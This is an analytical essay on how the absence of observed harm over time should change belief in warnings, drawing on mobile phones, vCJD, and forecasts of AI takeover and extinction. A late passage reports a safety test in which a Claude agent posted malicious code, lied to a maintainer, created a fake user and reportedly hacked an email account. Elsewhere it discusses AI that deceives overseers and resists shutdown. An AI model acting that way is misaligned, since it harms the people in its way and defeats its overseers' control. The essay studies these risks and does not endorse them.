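| 40 years | None | 46% | 33% |
| 5 years | None | 20% | under 1% |
| 40 years | Half within 10 years, then none | 63% | 50% |
| 5 years | Half within 10 years, then none | 33% | under 1% |

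If no warnings are refuted, ten quiet years barely lower the chance that a warning is true when proof usually takes 40 years, but lower it a lot when proof usually takes five. In the third row the chance rises, because ten years of scrutiny have removed 50 of the 100 false warnings but only 16 of the true ones, so those still open are mostly true. An open warning becomes more likely to be true whenever scientists refute false warnings faster than they prove true ones.

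The assumed lag can therefore change the direction of the result as well as its size. Two assessors may agree that half of false warnings fail within ten years but assume different lags, so that one lowers the chance to 33 per cent and the other raises it to 63. It would stay at 50 per cent only if the median lag were also ten years. For warnings about cancer, the first two rows are usually more realistic in the early decades, since refuting such a warning takes about 30 years or more under IARC's rules.

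The shape of the lag distribution also matters. Exponential lags allow some proofs in the first year, which is unlikely for a disease that takes decades to appear. Suppose instead that no proof can come for 20 years, and that scientists then prove half of the remaining true warnings every 20 years. The median lag is still 40 years, but after 20 years without proof, the chance that a warning is true remains 50 per cent, compared with 41 per cent under exponential lags. After 80 years without proof, the chance is lower under the delayed lags, at 11 per cent compared with 20 per cent.

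### What makes silence informative

These calculations assume that scientists had a fair opportunity to find the harm. If they had none, all the true warnings would still be unproved, and years without a finding of harm would not change the chance that a warning is true. If that chance starts at 50 per cent, a study that finds nothing lowers it to 9 per cent when the study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real harm, but only to 47 per cent when it had a 10 per cent chance. Ten of the weaker studies that all found nothing would lower it to 26 per cent if their reasons for missing a real harm were unrelated. If they were all done too early, the other nine would add almost nothing to the first.

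Years without observed harm count against a warning only when enough people have been exposed for long enough. In 2001 an editorial in a medical journal said that a new American study "allays fears" about mobile phones and brain tumours. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (2013), by Hardell, Carlberg and Gee, points out that only 22 of the study's 782 patients with brain tumours had used a mobile phone for five years or more. Turner Brothers' early searches for cancer in asbestos workers had the same weakness.

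Researchers also need a measurement that can show the harm. The lead committee of 1926 had none for lost intelligence in children.

Finally, years without reported harm count against a warning only if somebody has been looking for the harm. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, about 3 per cent of it on their possible hazards. That is still about €850 million, so the small share does not prove neglect. An assessor needs to know whether any of that money paid for a study of the harm the warning describes.

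### Mobile phones in 2013

The debate over mobile phones shows that an apparent lack of harm can be much stronger evidence at a later date than at an earlier one. Analogue phones came into use in Sweden in the early 1980s, but heavy use began only at the end of the 1990s. The main fear was glioma, a malignant tumour of brain tissue. In 1998 Lieberman and Kwon included phones in a review of unfounded health scares. Hansen and Tickner disagreed in 2013 and listed the case as unresolved, because most scientific reviews had found no likely hazard in the first ten years of use but offered little evidence about longer use.

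Two groups asked people with and without brain tumours about their past phone use. Hardell's group in Sweden found that the odds of glioma were 2.5 times as high in people who had started using a mobile phone more than ten years earlier. Interphone, a study in 13 countries, found no increase overall, but 40 per cent higher odds among people who had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls. Fewer than 10 per cent of its patients had used a mobile phone for more than ten years.

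A Danish study used telephone companies' records instead of people's memories, and found no excess of glioma among people who had held a subscription for up to 13 years. However, Hardell and colleagues note that it counted 200,507 company subscribers, who were probably heavy users, as unexposed.

In 2011 IARC classified radiofrequency fields, the kind that phones emit, as possibly carcinogenic. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Mobile phones and cancer* (2013) was somewhat more sceptical, finding no clear and consistent evidence of a higher risk in up to about 13 years of use. The council also pointed out that in the Interphone study, several groups with fewer hours of calls had a lower risk than non-users. Phones are unlikely to protect against cancer, so this suggests errors in the study. But the council could not exclude a small increase in risk, and it thought ten years might be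 too short for an increase in tumours to appear.

The years without observed harm should therefore have changed a 2013 assessor's starting estimate very little. An editorial published with the Interphone results observed that nobody could have firmly identified any of today's established carcinogens, including tobacco, within about ten years of first exposure. Lieberman and Kwon had even less evidence in 1998, too little to establish their conclusion, though it may turn out to be right.

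### Mobile phones since 2013

By the 2020s researchers had many more long-term mobile phone users to study. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization, covered 63 articles on phones, transmitters and exposure at work. People who had ever used a mobile phone regularly had 1.01 times the glioma risk of those who had not. The analysis of long-term use included 1,423 glioma patients who had started at least ten years earlier, compared with about 350 in the evidence available to IARC in 2011.

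| Tumour, 10 or more years after first use | Risk relative to non-users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma, all studies | 1.13 | 0.91–1.41 |
| Glioma, without the Hardell group's pooled study | 0.97 | 0.87–1.08 |
| Glioma, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.95 | 0.85–1.05 |
| Meningioma (tumour of the brain's lining) | 1.00 | 0.90–1.12 |
| Acoustic neuroma (tumour of the hearing nerve), all studies | 1.22 | 0.86–1.74 |
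| Acoustic neuroma, studies with a low risk of bias | 1.00 | 0.78–1.29 |

Glioma risk did not rise with total hours of calls either. The reviewers concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones probably do not cause these tumours. There is much less evidence on children, with three studies and 733 young patients who had used phones.

Cancer registers provide a separate check. If 80 per cent of adults were long-term users and phones raised their risk of glioma by half, the number of gliomas would be 40 per cent higher than without phones. Three studies simulated how increases of this kind would have affected national rates, and found that a risk more than 1.5 times normal after ten years of use did not fit the recorded rates. But if phones raised the risk by only 10 per cent, the total would rise by 8 per cent, which changes in diagnosis could easily hide.

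Hardell and colleagues reject this use of registers. They argue that the Swedish register misses cases and that other causes of brain tumours may have changed over the same years. They also cite a 40 per cent rise in tumours of the brain and nervous system among Danish men between 2001 and 2010. Their first objection applies to Sweden more than to the other countries in the simulations. The second may be right, but only if the other causes declined by just enough to hide the effect of phones. Steady rates elsewhere should also count against the warning if the Danish rise counts in its favour.

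How strongly the evidence counts against a warning depends on how large a harm the warning claims. An assessor might start by giving a 50 per cent chance to phones having no effect and 50 per cent to their raising the long-term risk of glioma by half. If the confidence intervals capture all the uncertainty, the combined result for all studies lowers the chance of the harmful effect to about 7 per cent. If the possible increase is only 10 per cent, the same result raises its chance to about 64 per cent, but leaving out the Hardell group's study lowers it to about 8 per cent. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a large risk, but the verdict on a small one depends mainly on whether to trust a single set of studies that relied on people's memories.

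None of this rules out a cancer that takes 40 years to appear. A few early cases of mesothelioma can stand out, but people get gliomas without using phones, so the first few extra cases would probably go unnoticed. IARC's advisers gave radiofrequency fields high priority for re-evaluation in 2020–2024 and again for 2025–2029.

Some scientists still think the danger is real. In *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues argue that serious flaws undermine the review's conclusions. Hardell, one of the co-authors, had concluded with Carlberg in 2017 that radiofrequency radiation causes glioma, in *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* argues that the WHO's reviews provide no assurance of safety, partly because of reported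 harm to animals.

The animal evidence is the strongest reason for keeping the question open. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a 2025 review, reports high-certainty evidence linking exposure to two types of tumour in animals, the same two for which IARC had found limited evidence in people. It also warns that applying such results to people is particularly complex for radiofrequency fields, because nobody knows how they would cause cancer.

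An assessor could reasonably mark a warning of a large glioma risk within about 20 years as nearly refuted. A warning of a small or much later risk is still unresolved, though the newer evidence leaves less reason to believe it than there was in 2013.

### Variant CJD

Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught from cattle with "mad cow disease", mostly by eating beef. British doctors recognised it in 1996, and scientists soon accepted the cause. The warning about its scale remained unresolved because nobody knew how many people were already infected and would fall ill later.

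In the late 1990s, some pessimistic forecasts put deaths from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in the many hundreds or thousands. As late as 2010, Garske and Ghani, in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, predicted a long and uncertain continuation of the epidemic, with about 11 cases in the worst year and a plausible range of 1 to 65. Their median forecast for all future cases was 390, with a range of 84 to 3,000.

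Britain then had only seven more cases up to 2023, and the last patient died in 2016. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 178 cases in the UK and 54 elsewhere. The highest forecasts had assumed that many silent carriers would pass on the infection, for example through donated blood. Only three people are known to have developed the disease from transfusions, all given in the late 1990s, before Britain began filtering white cells out of donated blood.

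Surveys of surgically removed tonsils and appendixes made it hard to dismiss the larger forecasts, though their estimates of silent infection varied widely. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* describes results from none to about 1 in 2,000. In a country of 60 million people, the higher figure would mean 30,000 carriers. But later surveys also found the abnormal protein in samples from before the cattle epidemic and in people born after the strict food controls, so the protein may not always be a sign of infection from beef.

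The other discovery was that all but one of the confirmed patients who had a genetic test carried two copies of a variant called M at one point in the gene for the prion protein. About 40 per cent of people of European ancestry have two copies. The other patient, who died in 2016, had one copy of M and one of another variant, V. In related diseases, people with this combination have sometimes fallen ill 40 or even 50 years after infection. British exposure peaked in 1989, so a second wave could come in the 2030s.

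People with two copies of M fell ill after about 12 years on average, so nearly all the cases from the peak years should have appeared by 2025. For everyone else, 36 years might still be too early, so a lack of cases among them is weaker evidence against the warning.

Roberts and colleagues used the same reasoning as the updating formula, but with many possible lags instead of one. They tried different incubation periods and infection risks for the second group, and gave most weight to combinations that made a single case in 2016 likely. They estimated a 48 per cent chance of no further cases and an average of 2.7. Using a distribution with more very long incubation periods raised the average to 6.6.

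Under the most pessimistic scenario, there would be 65 more cases of variant CJD, five or six of them between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, about three should have appeared by September 2025, but none had. If doctors recognised every case, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent. But doctors may be missing cases. The patient who died in 2016 had symptoms more like those of ordinary CJD, and the share of suspected cases that are autopsied has fallen from 70–80 per cent to under 10 per cent in two decades.

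Even so, a year without observed harm is easier to interpret for vCJD than for phones. Pathologists can recognise vCJD from brain tissue, and it almost always comes from infected cattle, so researchers can count cases directly. To detect harm from phones, they have to find more gliomas than would have occurred anyway.

### Lags without a limit

Someone who warns of a harm with a long incubation period can explain any number of quiet years by saying that the harm needs more time. Critics object that a warning defended this way can never be shown wrong, and they are right if the lag has no limit. In the formula, an unlimited lag keeps *S*ᵤ(*t*) at 100 per cent forever, so the passage of time never lowers the chance. But *S*ᵤ(*t*) can stay at 100 per cent only if proof never comes. Anyone who expects proof eventually must expect it to be more likely by some dates than by others, so every year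 in which it could have come but did not is at least slight evidence against the warning.

A warning should include an expected lag, preferably as a median and a date by which proof would be almost certain. It should also include the size of the harm and a study whose negative result the author would accept. Forecasts for vCJD were useful despite their huge ranges because they gave case numbers and dates, so later researchers could see which scenarios had failed.

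Hardell and colleagues write that solid tumours, including brain cancers, can take 15 to 45 years on average to appear. Heavy phone use began around 1998, so that range runs from 2013 to 2043. If proof were equally likely to appear at any time in that period, a warning that started with a 50 per cent chance of being right would fall to 36 per cent by 2026 and zero by 2043 if no proof appeared. This is a crude reading of their range, because latency does not include the time needed for studies and argument, but it shows that even a wide range makes a warning testable.

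An author may have good reason to lengthen a stated lag. For example, researchers had evidence from related diseases that some people infected with vCJD might take 40 years or more to fall ill. Without such evidence, the failure of the earlier prediction should still count against the warning. Suppose an author predicts a median lag of five years, then changes it to 40 after ten years without harm. If the prediction had been 40 years from the start, the chance that the warning is true would now be 46 per cent. But if the assessor originally considered the two lags equally likely, about 55 of every 100 true warnings would still be open after ten years, along with all 100 false ones. The chance is then 55 in 155, or 35 per cent.

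People who say that years without observed harm show a product is safe have to meet the same standard. They should state how many people have used it, for how long, and how likely the existing studies were to find the harm if it were real.

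## Warnings about AI that have not yet come due

People who doubt warnings about AI often point to earlier warnings that failed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller quotes predictions that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, that war with the Soviet Union was certain, and that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. When those and later dangers subsided, he writes, "cosmic alarmists were left with AI". Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, adds overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. "It seems the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply," he writes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*.

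Other critics think the AI warnings have already failed. In the campaign essay *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) recalls years of talk about lost jobs, extinction and loss of control, and writes, "None of that has come to pass." He thinks people in the industry spread these fears to make their products look powerful.

In *The doomers were right*, algon33 recalls that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that a mistake about coffee is no reason to expect AI to be harmless. That is a fair answer to a single example, but Mueller and Landau-Taylor offer a long list of supposedly failed warnings. Such a list starts to look like a base rate, so it matters whether the warnings really failed.

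| Warning | Date or condition | State today |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will wipe out European civilisation (Stanley Baldwin, 1932) | The next great war | Refuted by 1945 |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation (Paul Ehrlich, 1968) | The 1970s | Refuted |
| Industrial waste will make the world uninhabitable (*The Limits to Growth*, 1972) | Emissions keep growing | Condition largely removed |
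| A nuclear world war is unavoidable (Hans Morgenthau, 1979) | None | Unresolved, and less likely than it looked |
| Smoke from a nuclear war will cause worldwide famine (1980s) | A large nuclear war | Untested |

Baldwin and Ehrlich were clearly wrong, and any count should include their failures. The other three are harder to score. Landau-Taylor himself explains that wealthy countries dealt with pollution by requiring scrubbers and other controls, so those measures may have prevented that harm. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint has prevented nuclear war, the people who warned of one may have been right about the danger.

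Landau-Taylor also accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning on its technical merits. His list is still a good reason to distrust confident announcements of doom, but not to call a warning false before its predicted date.

### Warnings with and without dates

An assessor can sort warnings about AI by when, if ever, they could be scored. In the table, *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people, and *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

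| Group | Warning | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline passed | Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, June 2023: the models expected in two years could bring threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans" | June 2025 |
| Deadline passed | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, July 2023: "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack | July 2026 |
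| Deadline ahead | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, May 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2043 |
| Deadline ahead | Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, November 2026: "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" | November 2029 |
| Deadline ahead | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, 2026: a chance of over 10% that humanity dies out within a decade | 2036 |
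| Depends on a capability | Christiano, 2026: "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects people to "permanently lose control of it" | After superintelligence exists |
| No date or trigger | Clifford, June 2023, on the chance that AI wipes out humanity: "I think it is not zero" | Never |

Neither Clifford nor Amodei predicted a mass killing with an AI-designed weapon, so the absence of one does not show that either of the expired warnings was false. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Clifford was describing what would be possible "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time". Some headlines shortened this to AI killing many people within two years. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk* reports that Clifford then said these headlines did not reflect his views.

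In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in a biological attack that require specialist knowledge. The models of 2023 could supply some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He based his warning on extrapolating the trend in AI capabilities, and said it applied "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

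To score that warning, someone would have to test the models of mid-2026 with their safeguards removed and see whether they could supply every step. A lack of attacks would show little, because few people may have tried and Anthropic had already started adding guardrails when Amodei testified. He also expected AI to bring "extraordinary insights" in many sciences on the same schedule, which is easier to check. That expectation held up well in mathematics, at least. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November 2026 Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

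Hinton's estimate is about when AI will become smarter than people. He gave it in a newspaper interview that Technology Times reposted, adding that he "wouldn't rule out a year or two" or as long as 100 years. He makes a separate claim about harm in KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), where he says that such systems "could decide to take over". If AI becomes smarter than people in 2035, his estimate will have come true, but his warning about a takeover will only just have become testable.

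Christiano defines the takeover he warns of unusually clearly. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. An assessor in November 2029 should be able to say whether that has happened. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also warned of a risk of human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*), so several of these deadlines fall in the mid-2030s.

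Many warnings give no date, even when they include a probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk has put it as high as 20, and Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures show how worried the speakers are, but without a deadline nobody can ever mark them wrong.

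### A stated risk is not a prediction

Most of these people gave a probability, and several gave one well under 50%. Christiano said that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Someone who believes that should still expect no takeover by November 2027.

A year without the predicted harm would be slight evidence against someone who had put the annual risk at 10 per cent. If an assessor at first finds annual risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally believable, a quiet year has a 90 per cent chance under the higher figure and a 99 per cent chance under the lower one. After such a year, the assessor should give the higher figure a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

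Bolder statements are easier to test. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". A reader might initially think this estimate is as likely to be right as one of 1 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over three years. Three years at full speed without a takeover would then lower the probability that Christiano was right from 50 to 34 per cent. But his estimate doesn't apply if governments or companies slow development.

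Mueller finds a warning of a 10 per cent risk convenient for the people who give it, because if nothing has happened in ten years they will be free to claim "that they were 90 percent right". He is correct that survival would not refute their estimate, but it would not confirm it either, since someone who had put the risk at 1 per cent, or zero, would have predicted the same outcome with more confidence.

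Weather forecasters avoid this difficulty because they make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10 per cent chance. Nearly all the warnings about AI takeover and extinction concern the same event. If it does not happen by 2036, Hubinger and everyone else who gave ten-year odds will share one outcome, so an assessor should count their forecasts as a single case.

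### When the clock starts

Measuring the lag from the first warning made sense for asbestos and tobacco because people were already breathing the dust or smoke. If Henderson had warned about leaded petrol in 1900, more than twenty years before anyone sold it, the absence of harm from its exhaust fumes between 1900 and 1923 would not have been evidence for or against his warning.

A warning about superintelligence cannot come due before superintelligence exists. Nobody has been exposed to it yet, so time without harm does not change the probability that the warning is correct. The latency period should be counted from the day superintelligence first exists.

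The choice of clock changes the result even for a recent warning. The next table shows how a warning from 2023 scores in 2026 under the updating formula if nobody refutes false warnings in the meantime.

| Assumption | Chance true in 2026, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The capability does not exist yet, so the clock has not started | 50% | 10% |
| The clock started in 2023, median lag 40 years | 49% | 9.5% |
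| The clock started in 2023, median lag 5 years | 40% | 7% |

The figures of 50 and 10 per cent are round numbers that make the changes easy to see, not estimates for AI. Three years is a short time on any of these assumptions, and even with a five-year median lag it lowers a probability of 50 per cent only to 40 per cent. Anyone who thinks the warnings of 2023 have already been discredited must be assuming a much shorter lag or have thought them unlikely from the start.

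When a warning depends on a future capability, waiting tests one part of it, the forecast of when that capability will arrive. If 2043 passes and AI is still no smarter than people, Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years will have been wrong. But Christiano's statement that people would lose control of a badly aligned superintelligence will be as untested as it was in 2026. If nobody ever builds one, because it proves impossible or because governments forbid it, that warning will never be vindicated or refuted.

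Other warnings can already be tested. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, have millions of opportunities to misbehave. A warning that they will deceive people to finish a task has been testable since companies began using them, and years without such deception would have counted against it.

### Doses instead of years

Even after the waiting period for a warning has begun, calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring it. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an untested drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, so the doctor warns against going higher, and is wrong again at the next dose. By the time the patient reaches a dangerous dose, the doctor has a record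 of false alarms and the patient has stopped listening.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose. If it is dangerous, the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 milligrams. The patient raises the dose by 100 milligrams at a time.

| Highest dose survived | Chance that the drug is dangerous | Chance that the next 100 mg is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0% |
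| 100 mg | 47% | 5.3% |
| 500 mg | 33% | 6.7% |
| 900 mg | 9% | 9.1% |

Each safe dose is evidence that the drug is harmless, so a patient who has survived 900 milligrams is right to believe that it probably is. But the next dose is also the riskiest so far if the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If most dangerous drugs kill at low doses instead, the next dose becomes less risky after each safe one.

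A repeated warning that has not come true keeps most of its credibility only if it claimed a small risk at each step. Scott Alexander's calculation on Astral Codex Ten concerns fears that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. He starts with even odds that the fear is justified and assumes that, if it is, each new weapon carries a 2 per cent risk of a nuclear strike. After three weapons without a strike, the chance that the fear is justified falls only to 48.5 per cent. With a risk of 50 per cent per weapon, it would fall to 11 per cent. Likewise, anyone who announced that each new AI model would probably be catastrophic should by now have lost most of their credibility, while someone who gave each model a small chance of catastrophe has lost little.

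For AI, the equivalent of dose is capability, which can rise a great deal in a few years. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei measured the power of AI systems by multiplying three quantities. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of the chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates give roughly a 6- to 20-fold increase each year, or about 180- to 8,000-fold over three years if they hold.

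In three years, people have used AI systems with a wide range of capabilities, but most of their experience is with systems far weaker than the latest ones. We can infer as little about superintelligence from that experience as the 1926 committee could infer about the streets of 1970 from two years of light exposure to leaded exhaust. An assessor who counts the years without the predicted harm should also record how capable the systems were in each year.

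### Sudden harms and slow ones

Many of the harms that people fear from AI would be sudden, with nothing like the long latency of asbestos diseases. An engineered epidemic would become apparent within weeks, and a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would be hard to miss. Any long wait would come before the event, while developers are still building the capability or before anyone has misused it.

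A warning about a sudden harm should therefore lose credibility quickly once the capability is common. If AI models that can supply every step of a biological attack are widely used without safeguards for ten years and no attack occurs, the warner could not reasonably cite a 40-year lag and would have to explain what else had prevented an attack.

Hidden intentions are a possible exception. Axios lists the fear of a system that tricks the people overseeing it, gets around its safeguards and resists being switched off. A system that behaved well only until it was strong enough to do otherwise would produce years of good behaviour first. This would be a kind of latency, but its length would depend on when an opportunity came up. Quiet years would also be weaker evidence of safety, because a safe system and one waiting for an opportunity would both look harmless. Critics can reasonably ask how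 to tell the two apart, and anyone who gives this warning ought to name a test that would.

Other harms could be hard to detect, as lead's were. Amodei's testimony lists bias, misinformation and loss of privacy among the risks of existing systems, and mentions employment as a concern that could take a different form in each period. Suppose heavy use of AI made people slightly worse at reasoning for themselves. Nobody would notice the loss in one person, and soon there would be few people who had never used AI to compare them with. The companies would hold the best records of who had used what. The same conditions hid lead's effect on children's intelligence for half a century.

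A lag of decades is plausible for diffuse harms, even without a biological delay, because they are slow to detect. Researchers could shorten the lag with an early baseline, which ozone scientists had and lead researchers lacked. Tests of reasoning, schoolwork or trust from before AI was common will be valuable as baselines.

### What a misbehaving agent is evidence of

Incidents in 2026 gave assessors evidence to consider besides a lack of reported harm. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano described a safety test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent tried to complete its challenge by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied about what it had done and created a fake user to argue that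 the request was reasonable. Field adds that the agent hacked the maintainer's email.

Christiano and Hinton think such behaviour comes from how companies train AI. Christiano helped invent the usual method, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Hinton told the audience that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A system that has learned to get a high score may treat a person as an obstacle to that score, as this one did.

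The incident therefore vindicates Amodei's modest warning to the Senate in 2023 that, as AI systems gained autonomy, "we may face increasing challenges in controlling them". It also supports part of the mechanism behind the larger warning of takeover. It does not show whether a more capable system would seize power or whether people would fail to stop it, which are the claims that matter most in that warning.

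The closest parallel in the four histories is the ozone research of 1975 and 1976, when balloon measurements confirmed the chemistry but not how much ozone the world would lose. Evidence about a mechanism can also count against a warning. No nuclear war has tested the theory of nuclear winter. But Landau-Taylor reports that smoke from oil wells burning in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied.

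How much an incident should change an assessor's estimate depends on what the sceptics expected. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing an agent deceive people by 2026 if the takeover warning is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, because complicated software often misbehaves. An assessor who had given the warning an even chance of being true should then raise that to 60 per cent after seeing such an incident. If sceptics had also put the chance of the incident at 90 per cent, the assessor's estimate should stay the same. Few people on either side wrote down their expectations beforehand, so both can claim afterwards that they predicted the incident.

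Hubinger's warning relies on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up its own development. Jones complains that there is no evidence for this process. That claim is too strong, because Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" in the ability of AI to accelerate AI research. But only a process that researchers can no longer follow or contain would confirm the warning, and a tool that speeds up their work is still some way from that.

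### The missing reference class

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimating the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. They write that extinction by AI has no reference class, "as it is an event like no other". People have tried classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

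Forecasters can sometimes manage without past cases if they have a good theory. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but they can work out how rare such impacts are from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters are left with personal judgement. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with strong records in general forecasting. Estimates near the top of the expert group were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the forecaster group, and few participants changed their minds after hearing the other side.

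Past success is little help in choosing between forecasters of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that he reports 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower. On a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so a person could overstate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

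This is a strong objection to treating Hubinger's 10 per cent as a measurement, or to multiplying it by eight billion lives to choose a policy. It does not show that the risk is small, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence "it may be too late". The objection also applies to the critics. If no past event resembles extinction by AI, then an assessor cannot use comparisons with coffee, overpopulation or the Cold War to show that the warnings are probably false.

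The objection is weaker for smaller harms. Cyberattacks, fraud, failures of automated machinery and slow effects on health or learning all have precedents, some of them close. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that the problem is a matter of degree, since no reference class fits exactly. An assessor could build a rough base rate for a warning that AI will make fraud more common, but it would be foolish to publish one for extinction.

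### Endless postponement

Landau-Taylor believes that people abandon predictions of apocalypse without admitting a mistake. They give an apocalypse "about twenty or thirty years to arrive", he writes, and then lose interest. Careful authors, he says, speak only of scenarios and possibilities, "which incidentally means they are never publicly proven wrong". He mentions *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 whose title many readers took as a predicted date. Its authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

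The note was fair, since a footnote had said the same from the start. The most likely year can easily come before the median, just as the most common age at marriage is lower than the average. Still, combining a title that names one year with a forecast that reaches well past it brings most of the publicity of a prediction with little of the risk of being wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligent AI would by default exterminate humanity, but he deliberately gives no dates, which may be honest but also means that his warning can never be counted wrong because a date has passed.

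Hinton has mostly moved his predicted dates for advanced AI closer, whereas someone who was simply postponing would keep moving them further away. Until 2023 he thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years off, and then he cut that to between 5 and 20. In a 2024 lecture he gave even odds on it arriving within 20 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. By April 2025 he thought human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less, as Fortune reports, and in November 2026 he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. One man's revisions do not show that he is right.

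Warnings that depend on a capability are more open to this abuse. Whatever AI can do in 2035, somebody can say that it is not yet real superintelligence and that the waiting period has not begun. Defining the trigger in advance would prevent this. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) offers a workable trigger by describing superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government", to which Christiano gives a one in three chance within a year unless development slows. An assessor could add a deadline for harm to follow the trigger and a list of measures that would count as slowing down. Without such a list, someone could use Christiano's condition to explain away almost any harmless outcome in 2029, since companies will surely have taken some precautions by then.

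Under the deadline rule, an assessor would wait until 2036 and then score the ten-year warnings made in 2026 together.

### Extinction leaves no record

Landau-Taylor notes that after all these predictions, "civilization has not been destroyed". But a list of past extinction warnings can never include one that came true, because nobody would have survived to make the list.

Suppose a hundred planets each receive one warning that a technology will cause extinction. If only one warning is true, ninety-nine planets survive, and if half are true, fifty survive. In both cases, an assessor on any surviving planet will find that no such warning has ever come true there. Somebody who could see all hundred planets would know how dangerous the technology was, but each assessor can see only one. Philosophers disagree about how much reassurance people may take from having survived, but the absence of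 fulfilled extinction warnings provides no evidence beyond survival itself.

This does not excuse every failed warning. Plenty of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, the ruin of Europe Baldwin expected, or the flooding of coastal cities by 2015, and historians would have recorded these events. The warnings did not come true, so they count against the people who made them, like any other failed prediction.

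Some of the AI harms that people warn about would leave witnesses. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" during or soon after an AI takeover, but he also considers that people might survive and lose only the power to decide their own future. Those survivors would be witnesses, though they might not be the ones keeping the records. An attack with an AI-designed disease, a collapse of critical infrastructure or a lasting fall in children's test scores would leave both witnesses and records, so assessors can count warnings of these harms like any others. They should leave the entry for extinction blank, because a zero would imply that someone had checked and could have found a different result.
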